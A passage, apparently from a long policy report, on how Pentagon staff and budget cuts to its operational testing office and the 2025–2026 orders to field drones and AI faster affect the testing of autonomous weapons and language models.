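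IDA also manages the Pentagon's raw test data, so the office lost access to data as well as analysts. Action officers told GAO that they could not get into the central collection for about two months, just as they were taking over programs from colleagues who had left. Old data are especially useful for testing AI systems, because a tester who can look up a drone's earlier flights can give them some weight instead of starting again with each retrained model.

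At least some of this support had returned by June 2026, when GAO described IDA as a current provider of analysis to the office. GAO also suggested that Congress consider whether the Pentagon should build its own store of digital test data, which would remain available if another contract were canceled. GAO was also concerned that the reorganization had reduced the number of secure rooms in which staff can work on classified programs, making those programs harder to oversee.

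### From 265 programs to 173

The oversight list shrank along with the staff. According to GAO, it held 237 programs in fiscal year 2021, 243 in 2022, 266 in 2023 and 265 in 2024. In 2025 it held 173, a drop of 92, or 35%. The earlier figures show no downward trend. The list was longest in the years when officials rewrote the testing rules and announced Replicator.

POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* gives lower totals than GAO, with 251 programs in May 2025 and 152 that August. Both sets of figures can be right, because POGO counted only programs marked for operational testing. A program may also be on the list for developmental or live-fire testing, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Oversight List* page. GAO's totals probably include some programs that DOT&E oversaw only for live-fire testing, and the two counts may also come from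 different dates.

GAO found that some programs were removed because they had finished testing, some because the Pentagon had canceled or merged them, and others because the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary. Removal after testing ends can be routine. For example, after the Air Force dropped 14 of its largest bunker-busting bombs on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the office concluded that they had worked as intended and took the bomb off the list, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*.

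The Army's new XM7 rifle is a more troubling case. POGO found that the office stopped overseeing the rifle's operational testing but kept its live-fire testing under review. Yet the office had found in its latest report that the rifle, with its computerized sight, had a low probability of completing a 72-hour wartime mission without a critical failure. A weapon with that record still needs operational testing. POGO also emphasizes the XM7's resemblance to the M16, another rifle that used a new type of ammunition. The comparison is a fair warning, but it isn't evidence that the XM7 will fail in the same way.

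These reasons are hard to separate from the shortage of staff. Before the memo, the office had about three listed programs for each authorized civilian post. With 45 posts and the old list, it would have had nearly six. The shorter list brought the ratio down to just under four. The office decided that oversight of the dropped programs was "no longer necessary" a few weeks after losing most of its reviewers. That may have been an honest judgment about priorities, but the office would probably have set them differently with more people. Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth how much the staff cuts had driven the removals, and whether the services or defense companies had helped choose which programs to drop.

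Action officers told GAO that, even with the shorter list, they each had more programs, programs in fields they didn't know, or both. One of the gaps in expertise was in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. Evaluating drones requires that expertise, as the effect of jamming on the early Ghost drones in Ukraine had shown.

The officers said the cuts made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls." As Military Times noted, this is a warning about risk, and GAO did not report a case of this happening. Such a case would be hard to find, because undocumented flaws don't appear in the records that auditors read. GAO's evidence on this point also comes from people whose office had just been cut and who had reason to stress the harm, but the staffing figures and the two-month loss of data don't depend on their opinions.

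### AI and autonomous programs on the list

GAO's table lists the number of programs but not their names, so it does not show how many of the 92 used AI. POGO's analysis includes the XM7 but no autonomous weapon. This evidence doesn't show that the office singled out AI programs for removal.

The office continued to report on some uncrewed systems. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has entries on the MQ-25 Stingray, a refueling drone that flies from aircraft carriers, and on the Army's air-launched effects, which are small drones that other aircraft release in flight. An entry shows only that the office had something to report about the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The program may have left the list since then, as the bunker-busting bomb did.

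Systems that were never on the list probably matter more than those removed from it. Cheap drones and software are rarely major programs, so the office usually reviews them only if the Director chooses to add them. When Hegseth ordered the office to drop "non-statutory" functions, he did not mention drones or AI. But many AI systems depend on this discretionary oversight, which is the easiest kind to give up when the office has too few people for the work the law requires.

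### The middle-tier gap

Middle-tier programs are the clearest example, because the office approves their test strategies only if they are on the oversight list. Congress provided $10.6 million for fiscal year 2024 to widen the office's oversight of these programs. In February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 were on the list, according to GAO figures that Military Times reported.

The rules on testing still apply to the other 95 or so, but the services oversee the testing themselves. For an unlisted Army drone, Army officials can approve the test plan, accept a small number of easy flights and judge the results without the operational testing office's agreement.

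Some of these programs may be too small or too simple to need independent review, and an office with 45 civilian posts couldn't study 110 of them closely anyway. The February count doesn't by itself prove that the 2025 cuts caused the gap, because Congress exempted the middle tier from the rules for major programs nearly a decade before the memo. More worryingly, the action officers told GAO that the services could use the middle tier to avoid certain operational and live-fire tests. GAO reported this as a possibility and gave no example of a service doing so. It also called the middle tier "a growing area," so a fixed number of reviewers would cover a shrinking share of it.

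GAO made no formal recommendations but suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee middle-tier and classified programs in some form. This would address the cause directly, because the Director would no longer have to choose between these programs and the ones the law already names. The requirement would also add to the office's work, and GAO also asked whether the Director has enough authority over staffing.

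### Money for testing and for autonomous weapons

The office cost about $377 million to run, according to fiscal year 2025 budget documents that CBS News cited. Hegseth's promised saving of more than $300 million is about 80% of that, which seems to be where critics get the figure of an 80% budget cut. The saving is a projection in a memo, and actual spending may have fallen by less.

Salaries can account for very little of the promised saving. Eliminating 96 civilian posts, the largest number anyone gives, would save $24 million a year if each post cost $250,000. Nearly all the rest would have to come from contracts and other activities. The office seems to have later bought back some of IDA's analysis, which would have reduced the saving.

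For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds, Responsible Statecraft reported. A cut of that size from the 2025 figure would leave about $126 million, roughly $50 million more than Hegseth's savings would have left. The table lists these sums alongside money for autonomous weapons, and separates what Congress provided from what the Pentagon requested or projected.

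| Purpose | Period | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider oversight of the middle tier | Fiscal 2024 | $10.6 million | Appropriation |
| Replicator, new money | First year | $200 million | Appropriation |
| Replicator, money from other programs | First year | $300 million | Pentagon request |
| Operational testing office | Fiscal 2025 | About $377 million | Pentagon budget documents |
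| Saving from cuts to the office | Each year after the memo | More than $300 million | Pentagon projection |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | Fiscal 2026 | $225.9 million | Starting budget |
| Operational testing office | Fiscal 2027 | Two-thirds less | Pentagon request |
| Autonomous warfare | After fiscal 2026 | About $54 billion | Headline figure for the Pentagon's plans, in Defense One |

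The last figure is more than 140 times what the testing office cost in 2025. The comparison exaggerates the neglect of testing as a whole, because a weapon's own budget covers its test flights, and a larger drone budget could fund more of them. It better reflects the neglect of independent testing, because the Pentagon proposed to spend far more on autonomous weapons and far less on the one office that judges weapons for both the Secretary and Congress.

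If Scharre is right, testing capacity should shrink while spending on AI grows, and that is close to what happened here. Flournoy's group expected leaders who wanted AI quickly to pay for the testing that would make it usable, but they cut this office instead. But the cut affected tests of rifles and ships as well as drones, and Hegseth justified it by citing redundancy and cost. An administration that wanted a smaller bureaucracy might have made the same cut even without competition with China.

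In its annual report, the office also called for "significant and sustained investments" in modernizing test infrastructure, so that testers can imitate enemy systems that use AI and other technologies. Warren and Norcross said that the services were reducing their own test capabilities. If they are right, the services are less able to take over work that the office has dropped, which weakens the argument that the office was redundant.

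### How the smaller office planned to work

In March 2026, Quade presented the office as a partner in faster fielding. The annual report links the office's work to Hegseth's plan to overhaul weapons purchasing. Quade wrote that testers would have to take "more extreme measures" to reduce or even eliminate the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. The slogan "Weapons That Work — Faster" now appears on the office's website.

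Much of this is sensible and does not require weaker evidence. GAO had been urging the Pentagon to bring testers in earlier and share data sooner. Quade also wanted to keep careful statistical design, which gets more information from each flight, and to check simulations rigorously against physical tests.

The plan relies more on other people's data, including the contractor's own tests. Such data can be good, but someone independent has to check the test conditions, such as whether the maker flew its drone in fog or only on clear mornings. Quade wrote that testing advanced systems takes "a tremendous amount of deep and broad cutting-edge expertise." His office had just lost much of that expertise. GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes but concluded that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle.

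### What Congress did

Both Republicans and Democrats were uneasy about the cuts. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said in June 2025 that they "would amount to a reversal of congressional policy." Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, called them "reckless and damaging." Robert Behler, who ran the office during President Trump's first term, doubted that about 30 people could do everything the law requires, especially produce the annual report, which was 498 pages for 2024.

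In section 904 of the defense act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Secretary to ensure that each budget request includes enough money for the office to do its legal duties. The act also calls for resources to pay research centers such as IDA. Congress did not set a minimum staff size or budget, so the Pentagon could still argue that a much smaller budget was enough. Warren and Norcross wrote that GAO's findings showed the Pentagon was not meeting the requirement.

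Congress also directed the office to report within 60 days of the 2026 spending law on how the reorganization had affected its testing work. Military Times reported that the office had not done so by May 2026. In June, GAO reported that the office was analyzing its workforce and workload in response to questions from Congress. That analysis might show whether 45 civilian posts are enough, but the office was doing it a year after the layoffs.

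### The end of public test reports

Outsiders could follow some of this because the office had long published its annual reports and oversight lists online. In July 2026 its publications page still linked to a public version of the oversight list, dated May 14. On July 30 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports, according to POGO. By August, readers needed a Common Access Card, the identity card used by the military and its contractors, to open the list from the website.

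The official reason for the removal was security. The Pentagon told Responsible Statecraft that adversaries reading test reports could use AI and other tools to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American weapons. Officials did not cite savings as a reason, though they had claimed savings from the staff cuts the year before.

The worry has some basis, because a list of a weapon's failures is useful to an enemy and AI makes it much easier to collect small clues from thousands of pages. But the office already leaves classified findings out of its public reports, and any government that wanted the old ones has had years to save copies. Hiding them now mostly affects people who had no reason to keep copies. The removal was also incomplete, since as of August 17 anyone who knew the documents' web addresses could still open them. POGO collected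 the ones it could find and published them in its own archive.

The legal case against the removal looks strong. One law requires the Director to give Congress an unclassified version of the annual report that needs no "safeguarding or dissemination controls," and another requires the Pentagon to post reports to Congress on a public website. POGO concluded that the removal appears to break federal law. Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and explain the decision by August 26. Voters, journalists and outside engineers lose more than Congress, which is still legally entitled to the reports. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, therefore overstates the loss for Congress when he says, in Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), that it would have much less information for deciding how to buy weapons.

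Under President Biden, the Pentagon had moved to mark the reports as controlled information, which would also have kept them from the public, but it gave up after protests. Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional budget analyst, thinks the reports had already become much less critical, and that readers could once tell from them which weapons were succeeding and which were failing. When Responsible Statecraft asked whether future reports would be public, a Pentagon official did not say.

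## Orders to field faster, 2025–2026

While the operational testing office was shrinking, Defense Secretary Hegseth and President Trump issued a series of orders meant to get drones and AI to troops sooner. The orders could not repeal any law on testing, but nearly all the rules written specifically for testing AI are Pentagon policy, which can be changed by memo.

### Small drones, purchasing and the AI strategy

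On July 10, 2025, six weeks after cutting the testing office, Hegseth signed a memo titled "Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance." In the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), he summarized it as a commitment to build up American drone manufacturing, arm combat units with low-cost drones and train troops to fight with them. The 2025 memo withdrew policies that Hegseth considered too restrictive and let colonels and Navy captains buy small drones for their own units. It also treated those drones as consumables, more like ammunition than aircraft. Hegseth justified the changes by saying that adversaries were building millions of cheap drones a year while American units lacked them.

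The memo did not change Directive 3000.09, so an armed drone with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions still needed realistic developmental and operational tests, whoever bought it. In practice, a colonel who orders forty drones from a catalogue is unlikely to fly 299 test missions first, and will rely on whatever checks the drone passed to get into the catalogue.

The overhaul of weapons purchasing in November 2025 was broader, and its stated aim was faster delivery. Hegseth gave officials who run whole portfolios of weapons more freedom to trade performance against cost and schedule. He argued that troops were better off with an 85% solution now than with a perfect one still in testing. Testers still have to determine whether a weapon is an 85% solution or a 40% one. The statutes did not change, so a major program still needs its initial operational test before full production. The operational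 testing office later tied its plans for faster testing to this overhaul.

Hegseth's AI strategy, which the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, uses the language of competition more openly. Subtitled "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance," it starts from Trump's policy of sustaining American dominance in AI worldwide. Hegseth described the shift to military AI as a race and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed the risks of "imperfect alignment," which presumably means AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend. This is a judgment about AI in general, made before anyone has tested the system in question. It is probably right for software that sorts maintenance records, but whether it is right for a drone that picks out targets depends on how often the drone is wrong.

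The strategy also lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that slow AI down, along with data sharing, contracting and authorities to operate. To remove these blockers, it sets up a process that lets officials waive requirements that don't come from statute. This may be the most important change in any of the orders, because Directive 3000.09, the AI testing manual and the rule that puts listed middle-tier programs under the testing office are all Pentagon policy. If officials waived everything they could, only the tests Congress requires would remain, mainly for major programs and urgently needed weapons. Directive 3000.09 already has a waiver clause, which covers senior review but not testing, and it is unclear how the two waiver powers interact. Officials haven't announced any test waivers under the new process.

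Another part of the strategy requires vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. In the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), Xiaodon Liang thought this implied that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints.

### NSPM-11 clause by clause

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) to speed up the use of AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies and to protect that AI from foreign theft and manipulation, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). In the opening of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump blames slow adoption on the "undue bureaucracy" of earlier administrations and says competitors kept fielding AI "with little regard for appropriate human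 oversight or civil liberties." He presents AI adoption as a race, although he does not name China.

These are the clauses that bear most on testing and approval:

| Clause | Order | Deadline in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" | None |
| 2(c) | Use "rigorous" measures, including TEVV; keep vendors from altering systems without approval | None |
| 3(a) | Revise Directive 3000.09, then review it every year | September 3 |
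| 3(c) | Write a new policy for governing AI in national security systems | September 3 |
| 3(f) | Rescind the 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance | Immediate |
| 4(b) | Plan for access to computing, which should include an AI test range | September 3 |
| 5(e) | Write a joint strategy on AI risk and assurance | October 3 |
| 5(f) | Submit standard TEVV methods for review | October 3 |

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. EPIC, a privacy group, was harsher, accusing the administration in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Clause 2(a) supports the journal's reading fairly well, but the testing clauses don't, because they add work that agencies must finish on a deadline.

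Clauses 2(a) and 2(c) are compatible, since a necessary test is not an unnecessary barrier. But the memorandum doesn't define "unnecessary" and leaves that decision to the agencies it orders to move quickly. The testing clause is mandatory, but it doesn't specify who must run the tests or set a standard for passing them.

The memorandum also leaves robustness out of its TEVV requirement, even though agencies must ensure that AI systems are designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as performing without failure "under given conditions," and robustness as holding up in varied circumstances, even outside the intended ones. A drone designed to find tanks in the desert is reliable if it finds them there, and robust if it also finds them in snow. The sentence requiring TEVV lists only reliability, confidentiality, integrity, availability and interoperability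 as qualities to assure, so a program manager could comply with it by testing only in the desert.

The restriction on vendors requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system "without Federal Government knowledge and approval." Trump's stated reason was to protect troops who depend on the system. The restriction also helps with a problem testers have with any AI model, because the drone's maker can't quietly replace the version that passed the test. It does not require a retest when the government approves an update, so retesting still depends on the Pentagon's own rules.

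The standard TEVV methods were to come from the Director of National Intelligence and from the Pentagon, acting through the National Security Agency (NSA). NSA specializes in intercepting communications and securing computer systems, and the clause mentions "high-security AI systems." The methods may therefore deal more with whether an enemy can tamper with a model than with how well it does a task such as finding tanks. The clause gives no role to the operational testing office, which wrote the Pentagon's manual on testing AI. Common methods would still make it easier to compare one service's results with another's, but they don't commit anyone to a particular amount of testing, and the clause allows the agencies to keep the methods secret.

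The test range is still a long way off. The clause calls for a plan that "should" include a range, and the range depends on Congress providing the money. The national security commission had asked for new or updated ranges five years earlier.

### Testing duties in the 2024 memorandum

NSPM-11 replaced National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024. The Biden memorandum's governance framework covered AI in national security generally, including systems that aren't weapons. For uses it classed as high-impact, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, have it reviewed by people who had not developed it, and monitor it in service. Biden had also asked civilian and defense agencies to test new commercial models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks.

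Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance," which removed these duties at once, but the policy to replace them was not due for another 90 days. The duties may return in a similar form. Under NSPM-11, the new policy is supposed to match the rules for civilian agencies as closely as is "appropriate," and those rules require testing before agencies deploy high-impact AI.

The loss of the framework affected weapons less than other systems. The Army's imaginary drone still comes under Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's testing manual, neither of which depended on Biden's memorandum. No equivalent of Directive 3000.09 covers an intelligence agency's software for deciding which people to watch.

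### The revision of Directive 3000.09

NSPM-11 put a Pentagon policy document that NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* calls "relatively obscure" at the center of an argument in Washington. The revision was due on September 3. On August 13, the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the version of January 25, 2023, with no later change or related memo. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by early December.

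The delay isn't strong evidence of anything, since the previous rewrite also came out two months after the old text was due to expire. Officials may still be arguing over a draft, or they may have signed a version and kept it internal. If they signed one, the defense committees should know, because the law requires the Secretary to tell them about any change within 30 days. The 2023 text, with its testing duties, senior reviews and waiver clause, is still the latest public version.

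NSPM-11 gives the drafters little guidance. They must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and keep the directive consistent with the memorandum's general policy. That policy includes both the order to remove barriers and the order to test, so a drafter could cite it to support either stricter or looser rules. The annual review that follows could help the rules keep up with the technology, but it also gives officials a chance to loosen them.

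NSPM-11 contains a useful model for waivers. If a vendor has repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, an agency may keep the contract for up to a year under a waiver, and its head must report the exception to the White House within 30 days. The 2023 text sets no such time limit on a deputy secretary's waiver of senior review for an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon could adopt the one-year limit for weapons without slowing any urgent deployment.

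Outside experts have focused on definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right, alongside the drone that delivers the explosive. If the Pentagon agreed, the directive's testing requirements would clearly cover that software, which could affect far more strikes than any one type of drone. Noah Tan, writing for Just Security, wanted the existing definitions updated rather than overhauled.

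### One manager for most drones

On June 29, 2026, Hegseth put most drone programs under a single official, the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems, who reports to the deputy secretary. The portfolio includes the smaller classes of aircraft, most drone boats, ground robots, swarming software and counter-drone systems. Existing major programs are exempt. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had taken over Replicator's drones, now also reports to the manager.

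The Army's drone would probably fall into this portfolio. The manager would then refine its requirements, direct its budget and approve it at each milestone. The manager would also set its safety certification standards, decide when it was ready for mass production and oversee its operational test. The June memo therefore makes one office responsible for both buying and evaluating cheap drones, which Congress wanted to avoid when it created the operational testing office.

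The arrangement has some advantages for testing. The manager hasn't spent years promoting one service's preferred weapon, and may stop any system from being fielded, as far as the law allows. The deputy secretary must receive quarterly updates on operational test results. The manager also has to propose "criteria and milestones for production gates" within 120 days of appointment. Those criteria could include a minimum success rate or a minimum number of trials, neither of which the Pentagon's AI testing rules have so far required.

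The memo does not mention the operational testing office, and its Director is not a named member of the board that advises the manager. The office keeps its legal powers, and the Director could still add drones to the oversight list, but with 45 authorized civilian posts, the office would struggle to review many drones. About a year after ordering the testing office cut to 30 civilians, Hegseth exempted all drone posts from hiring freezes and layoffs.

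Information about failures may also become harder to get. The manager is due to receive authority to decide what to classify across the portfolio. The manager also leads the portfolio's dealings with Congress, and other Pentagon offices must coordinate with the manager before they talk to Congress about drone testing.

Hegseth gave much the same reason as in 2025, that adversaries make millions of drones a year and the United States had been slow to field its own. He called drones "essential to maintaining decisive military advantage," again without naming China.

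### Stricter rules for software

One order from this period added checks. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, approved an instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software" that took effect on September 8, 2026. According to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026), the instruction encourages developers to use AI but treats AI-generated code as "unverified input." That code must go through the same review and security testing as human-written code, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a function that affects security or safety.

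If the maker of the Army's drone used an AI model to rewrite the code that returns the drone to base after it loses signal, an engineer would have to approve the change. The developers would also keep a record of which models and important datasets they used to write or test the software. A tester who found a fault could use the record to look for the same fault elsewhere.

For AI-enabled capabilities in general, each part of the Pentagon must set requirements based on the risk of each use, verify before deployment that performance benchmarks are good enough, and monitor them in service. Like the 2024 manual, the instruction requires evidence but does not specify how much.

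The instruction's official purpose is to provide a baseline of security and accountability that lets teams "confidently adopt AI." The Pentagon is presenting checks as a way to speed up adoption, a rationale Flournoy's group would have welcomed. The difficulty will be finding enough reviewers. A developer with AI tools can produce much more code than before, and if the number of reviewers stays the same, they will either delay the work or read it less carefully.

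The Pentagon was also still writing test rules in other areas. The Department of War's *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026) took effect on July 15, replacing a 2022 instruction on testing cyber capabilities, and officials cleared it for public release. Two weeks later, the operational testing office took down 25 years of test reports.

### Counter-drone weapons and the "risk of inaction"

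Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons on September 28, 2026, and the Pentagon released it on October 2. The reason this time was unauthorized drone flights over American military bases, rather than China. Hegseth called small drones "the defining threat of our time."

Many of these weapons, such as jammers and supervised base defenses, are exempt from senior review. Their approval consists largely of safety, legal, radio-frequency and security reviews, which Hegseth wanted to speed up.

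Some of the changes save time without giving up evidence. The memo calls for a single Pentagon-wide approval process for "tested, validated systems," which would cut the wait for an authority to operate from months to days or weeks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). A joint task force will collect technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures for all reviewers to use. If the Army has already measured how far debris from a net gun travels, the Navy shouldn't need to measure it again unless it plans to use the gun somewhere very different, such as a crowded deck.

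The memo also changes reviewers' incentives. Officials must treat delay in handling counter-drone requests as an operational risk. They must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. A reviewer who blocked a weapon because it failed a safety test would therefore have to report a risk of inaction, but Vincent's account includes no matching duty to record approvals that turn out badly.

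Delay carries risk, which a rough calculation can compare with the risk of fielding a weapon before review. Suppose a base has a 2% chance of a drone attack each month, and a new gun would stop 60% of attacks. A four-month review then carries about a 5% chance of an attack that the gun would have stopped (4 × 2% × 60%). If the base instead fields the gun immediately and the crew fires it once a day, the chance that at least one shot endangers people nearby within 120 days is about 70% if one shot in 100 is dangerous (1 − 0.99¹²⁰), or about 1% if one in 10,000 is.

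If an accident and an attack would be about equally bad, the base should field the second gun immediately and keep the first one off the fence. But the base can't tell which gun it has without firing it many times under controlled conditions. The 5% figure alone gives officials only half of the comparison.

The corrected copy of November 5 made narrower changes. It removed the statement that the task force belongs to the drone manager's organization and references to a deputy general counsel who would have supported it. The task force's own legal adviser now sends completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's General Counsel. Hegseth also removed a line about that deputy helping to coordinate fielding reviews, but the reviews themselves apparently remain. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the correction.

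### What the Autonomous Warfare Command would control

Two days after signing the counter-drone memo, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He wants it established by October 1, 2027. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt will prepare for it. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service would also set up a component of the command.

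Nobody has publicly said what authority the command would have over testing. The best clue is the phrase "service-like". The services write their own requirements, buy their own weapons and run their own operational tests, so a command with the same authorities could test the drones it bought. It might also inherit the drone manager's role in overseeing tests and deciding on mass production, although officials have announced no such transfer.

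Hegseth said the command would "fuse procurement with operations at scale," so that troops, engineers and entrepreneurs could learn from each other and adapt quickly. Testers could benefit a great deal, because developers would hear about a fault within days from the unit that found it, and the people flying the drone would be those who have to fight with it. But the same commander would want the drones, buy them and judge them, so the command would need an outside tester even more than a service does.

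Project Agincourt's leaders set nearer deadlines on November 30, including an end-of-December deadline for talks with Congress about purchasing and service-like authorities. They gave the Autonomous Warfare Command a mission to build and sustain cheap drones rapidly and to win "the cost exchange" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). They did not mention testing in the mission. The leaders wrote that if Congress passes no legislation, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." He could delegate much of the authority that rests on policy, but not a power to skip tests that the law requires.

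The stated reason for the command was the experience of recent wars. Hegseth said the war in Ukraine had shown the need for a system built to adapt, more than for any particular type of drone.

### What Congress wants to know

Congress has mostly responded by asking for information. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, section 1066 of the defense act for fiscal year 2025 requires a yearly report on approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons. Lawmakers have also drafted a rule on waivers, recorded in AGORA, a Georgetown University database of AI laws and policies. It would require the Secretary of Defense to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09, explain the reasons, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last.

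A rule like this would require notice to Congress after a waiver is granted, but it would not prevent the waiver. It also covers only waivers under the directive or its successor, so officials who used the AI strategy's process to waive a requirement in the testing manual would not have to report it under this rule.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the defense act for fiscal year 2027, which it finished on June 10, five days after NSPM-11. The Arms Control Association reported that the draft would write the directive's review process into law and set criteria for TEVV. An autonomous weapon would have to allow human supervision, include a way to stop it, and keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. Those records would also make testing easier, because testers could see why a drone selected a particular target, such as a bus.

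The draft would make the operational testing office responsible for ensuring that these systems work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries." That would be a large new job for an office whose budget the Pentagon wanted to cut by two-thirds. The draft would also create a store of data on failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Most of the language came from two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy, which it apparently considered compatible with the testing requirements.

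In a letter dated June 12, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Hegseth six questions about the rewrite of Directive 3000.09 and requested answers within two weeks (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire, including strikes based on AI recommendations, and what would protect civilians in countries that host American forces. He also asked whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff working on civilian harm during development and testing.

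Gallego's main argument is that a country could field autonomous weapons first and still end up worse off against its rival. If one of these weapons kills an ally's troops or civilians, the ally may restrict American bases or overflight. An adversary that knows this has a reason to manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had studied that possibility. He offered no example of an enemy doing it, but jamming and deceptive inputs are common in drone warfare, so testers ought to look for such manipulation.

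### Is it better to field first and learn?

Supporters of the orders have a good case against the old schedules. A drone designed to beat today's jammers may be useless by next year, before a long test is finished. Units that get drones early can also find faults that no test range would reveal, as the Army brigade with Replicator's Switchblades did.

The argument is weaker for AI models than for airframes, because a soldier's good experience with the March version of a model is only partial evidence that the April version will work well. Fast adaptation therefore calls for more testing, or at least careful records of how each version performs in the field. The Senate committee's incident database comes closest of the 2026 proposals to providing those records, but it was still a draft in June.

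Some faults are also too dangerous to discover in use. A drone that loses its video feed in an exercise costs the Army a few thousand dollars, but the Army would learn that a drone had mistaken a school bus for a missile launcher only after the drone had killed children. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI center, wrote in February 2026 that large language models were not ready for national security settings, least of all for fully autonomous weapons. He can't easily be dismissed as an opponent of military AI, because he had led Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known early effort to field AI quickly.

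## Testing language models for military use, 2023–2026

Shanahan's warning concerned large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can attempt almost any written request. The Pentagon's 2024 manual on testing AI does not cover them. Yet by September 2026, a Pentagon website that offers them had drawn more than two million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), and American commanders had used a large language model in a war.

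### Why a language model is hard to certify

A tank detector has one job, so testers can show it pictures and count its mistakes. But a staff officer may use a language model to summarize maintenance logs, translate a message and draft an evacuation plan, and testers can't infer much about the quality of its plans from how well it summarizes logs. The Pentagon's principle of testing AI for defined uses is hard to apply to language models because nobody can list in advance everything that three million people might ask. Grading is also harder because two experts may disagree about whether a summary left out something important.

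Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) cites a benchmark in which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Asked about things that don't exist, the models invented answers up to 94% of the time. Newer models may do much better, but the range is a good reason to distrust any single reliability figure.

The makers also replace their models often, and each replacement may gain some abilities and lose others. Kane and Chaudhry argue that this makes the old approach of "test now, deploy forever" obsolete. The Army has the same problem with its imaginary drone, but it can demand the drone's training data in the contract. Commercial developers don't fully disclose their language models' training data, as GAO noted in October 2024. Without that data, testers can't rule out that a model had already learned the answers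 to the test.

### Task Force Lima and its toolkit

In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, Hicks set up Task Force Lima in the chief AI office to find and evaluate uses for generative AI. The task force was to last 18 months, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon's generative-AI task force* (2024). By November, Pentagon leaders had issued interim guidance on the technology's risks. DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance ‘delves into the risks’ of generative AI* described it as advice to every part of the department.

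The task force wanted people to try the models in a controlled space that also had test tools. One official called this "the only way that we're going to learn the limits" (GovCIO, *Pentagon Generative AI Task Force Releasing New Exploration Tool Soon*). Defense Tech Insights (2024) reported that in February 2024 the chief AI office also announced a partnership with Scale AI to develop a test framework for language models in defense.

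In an exercise on military medicine, volunteers and specialists outside the usual test offices tried to make language models fail and found more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, according to Healthcare IT News' *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*. The list is useful for fixing faults, but calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many attempts produced the 800 findings.

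The task force's conclusions were fairly cautious. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) lists "limited test and evaluation techniques" among the technical problems that should restrict where the military uses generative AI, along with invented facts and weak security. It recommends putting test teams inside pilot projects and retesting continuously. It also recommends closing the task force and dividing its work among permanent offices. The chief AI office would look for better test methods, with the operational testing office supporting it. Five months later Hegseth cut the testing office's staff.

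The official reasons for this work included the race argument. The summary quotes Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on the importance of language models to keeping America's advantage. But the task force treated the lack of test methods as an obstacle to adoption, much as Flournoy's group had.

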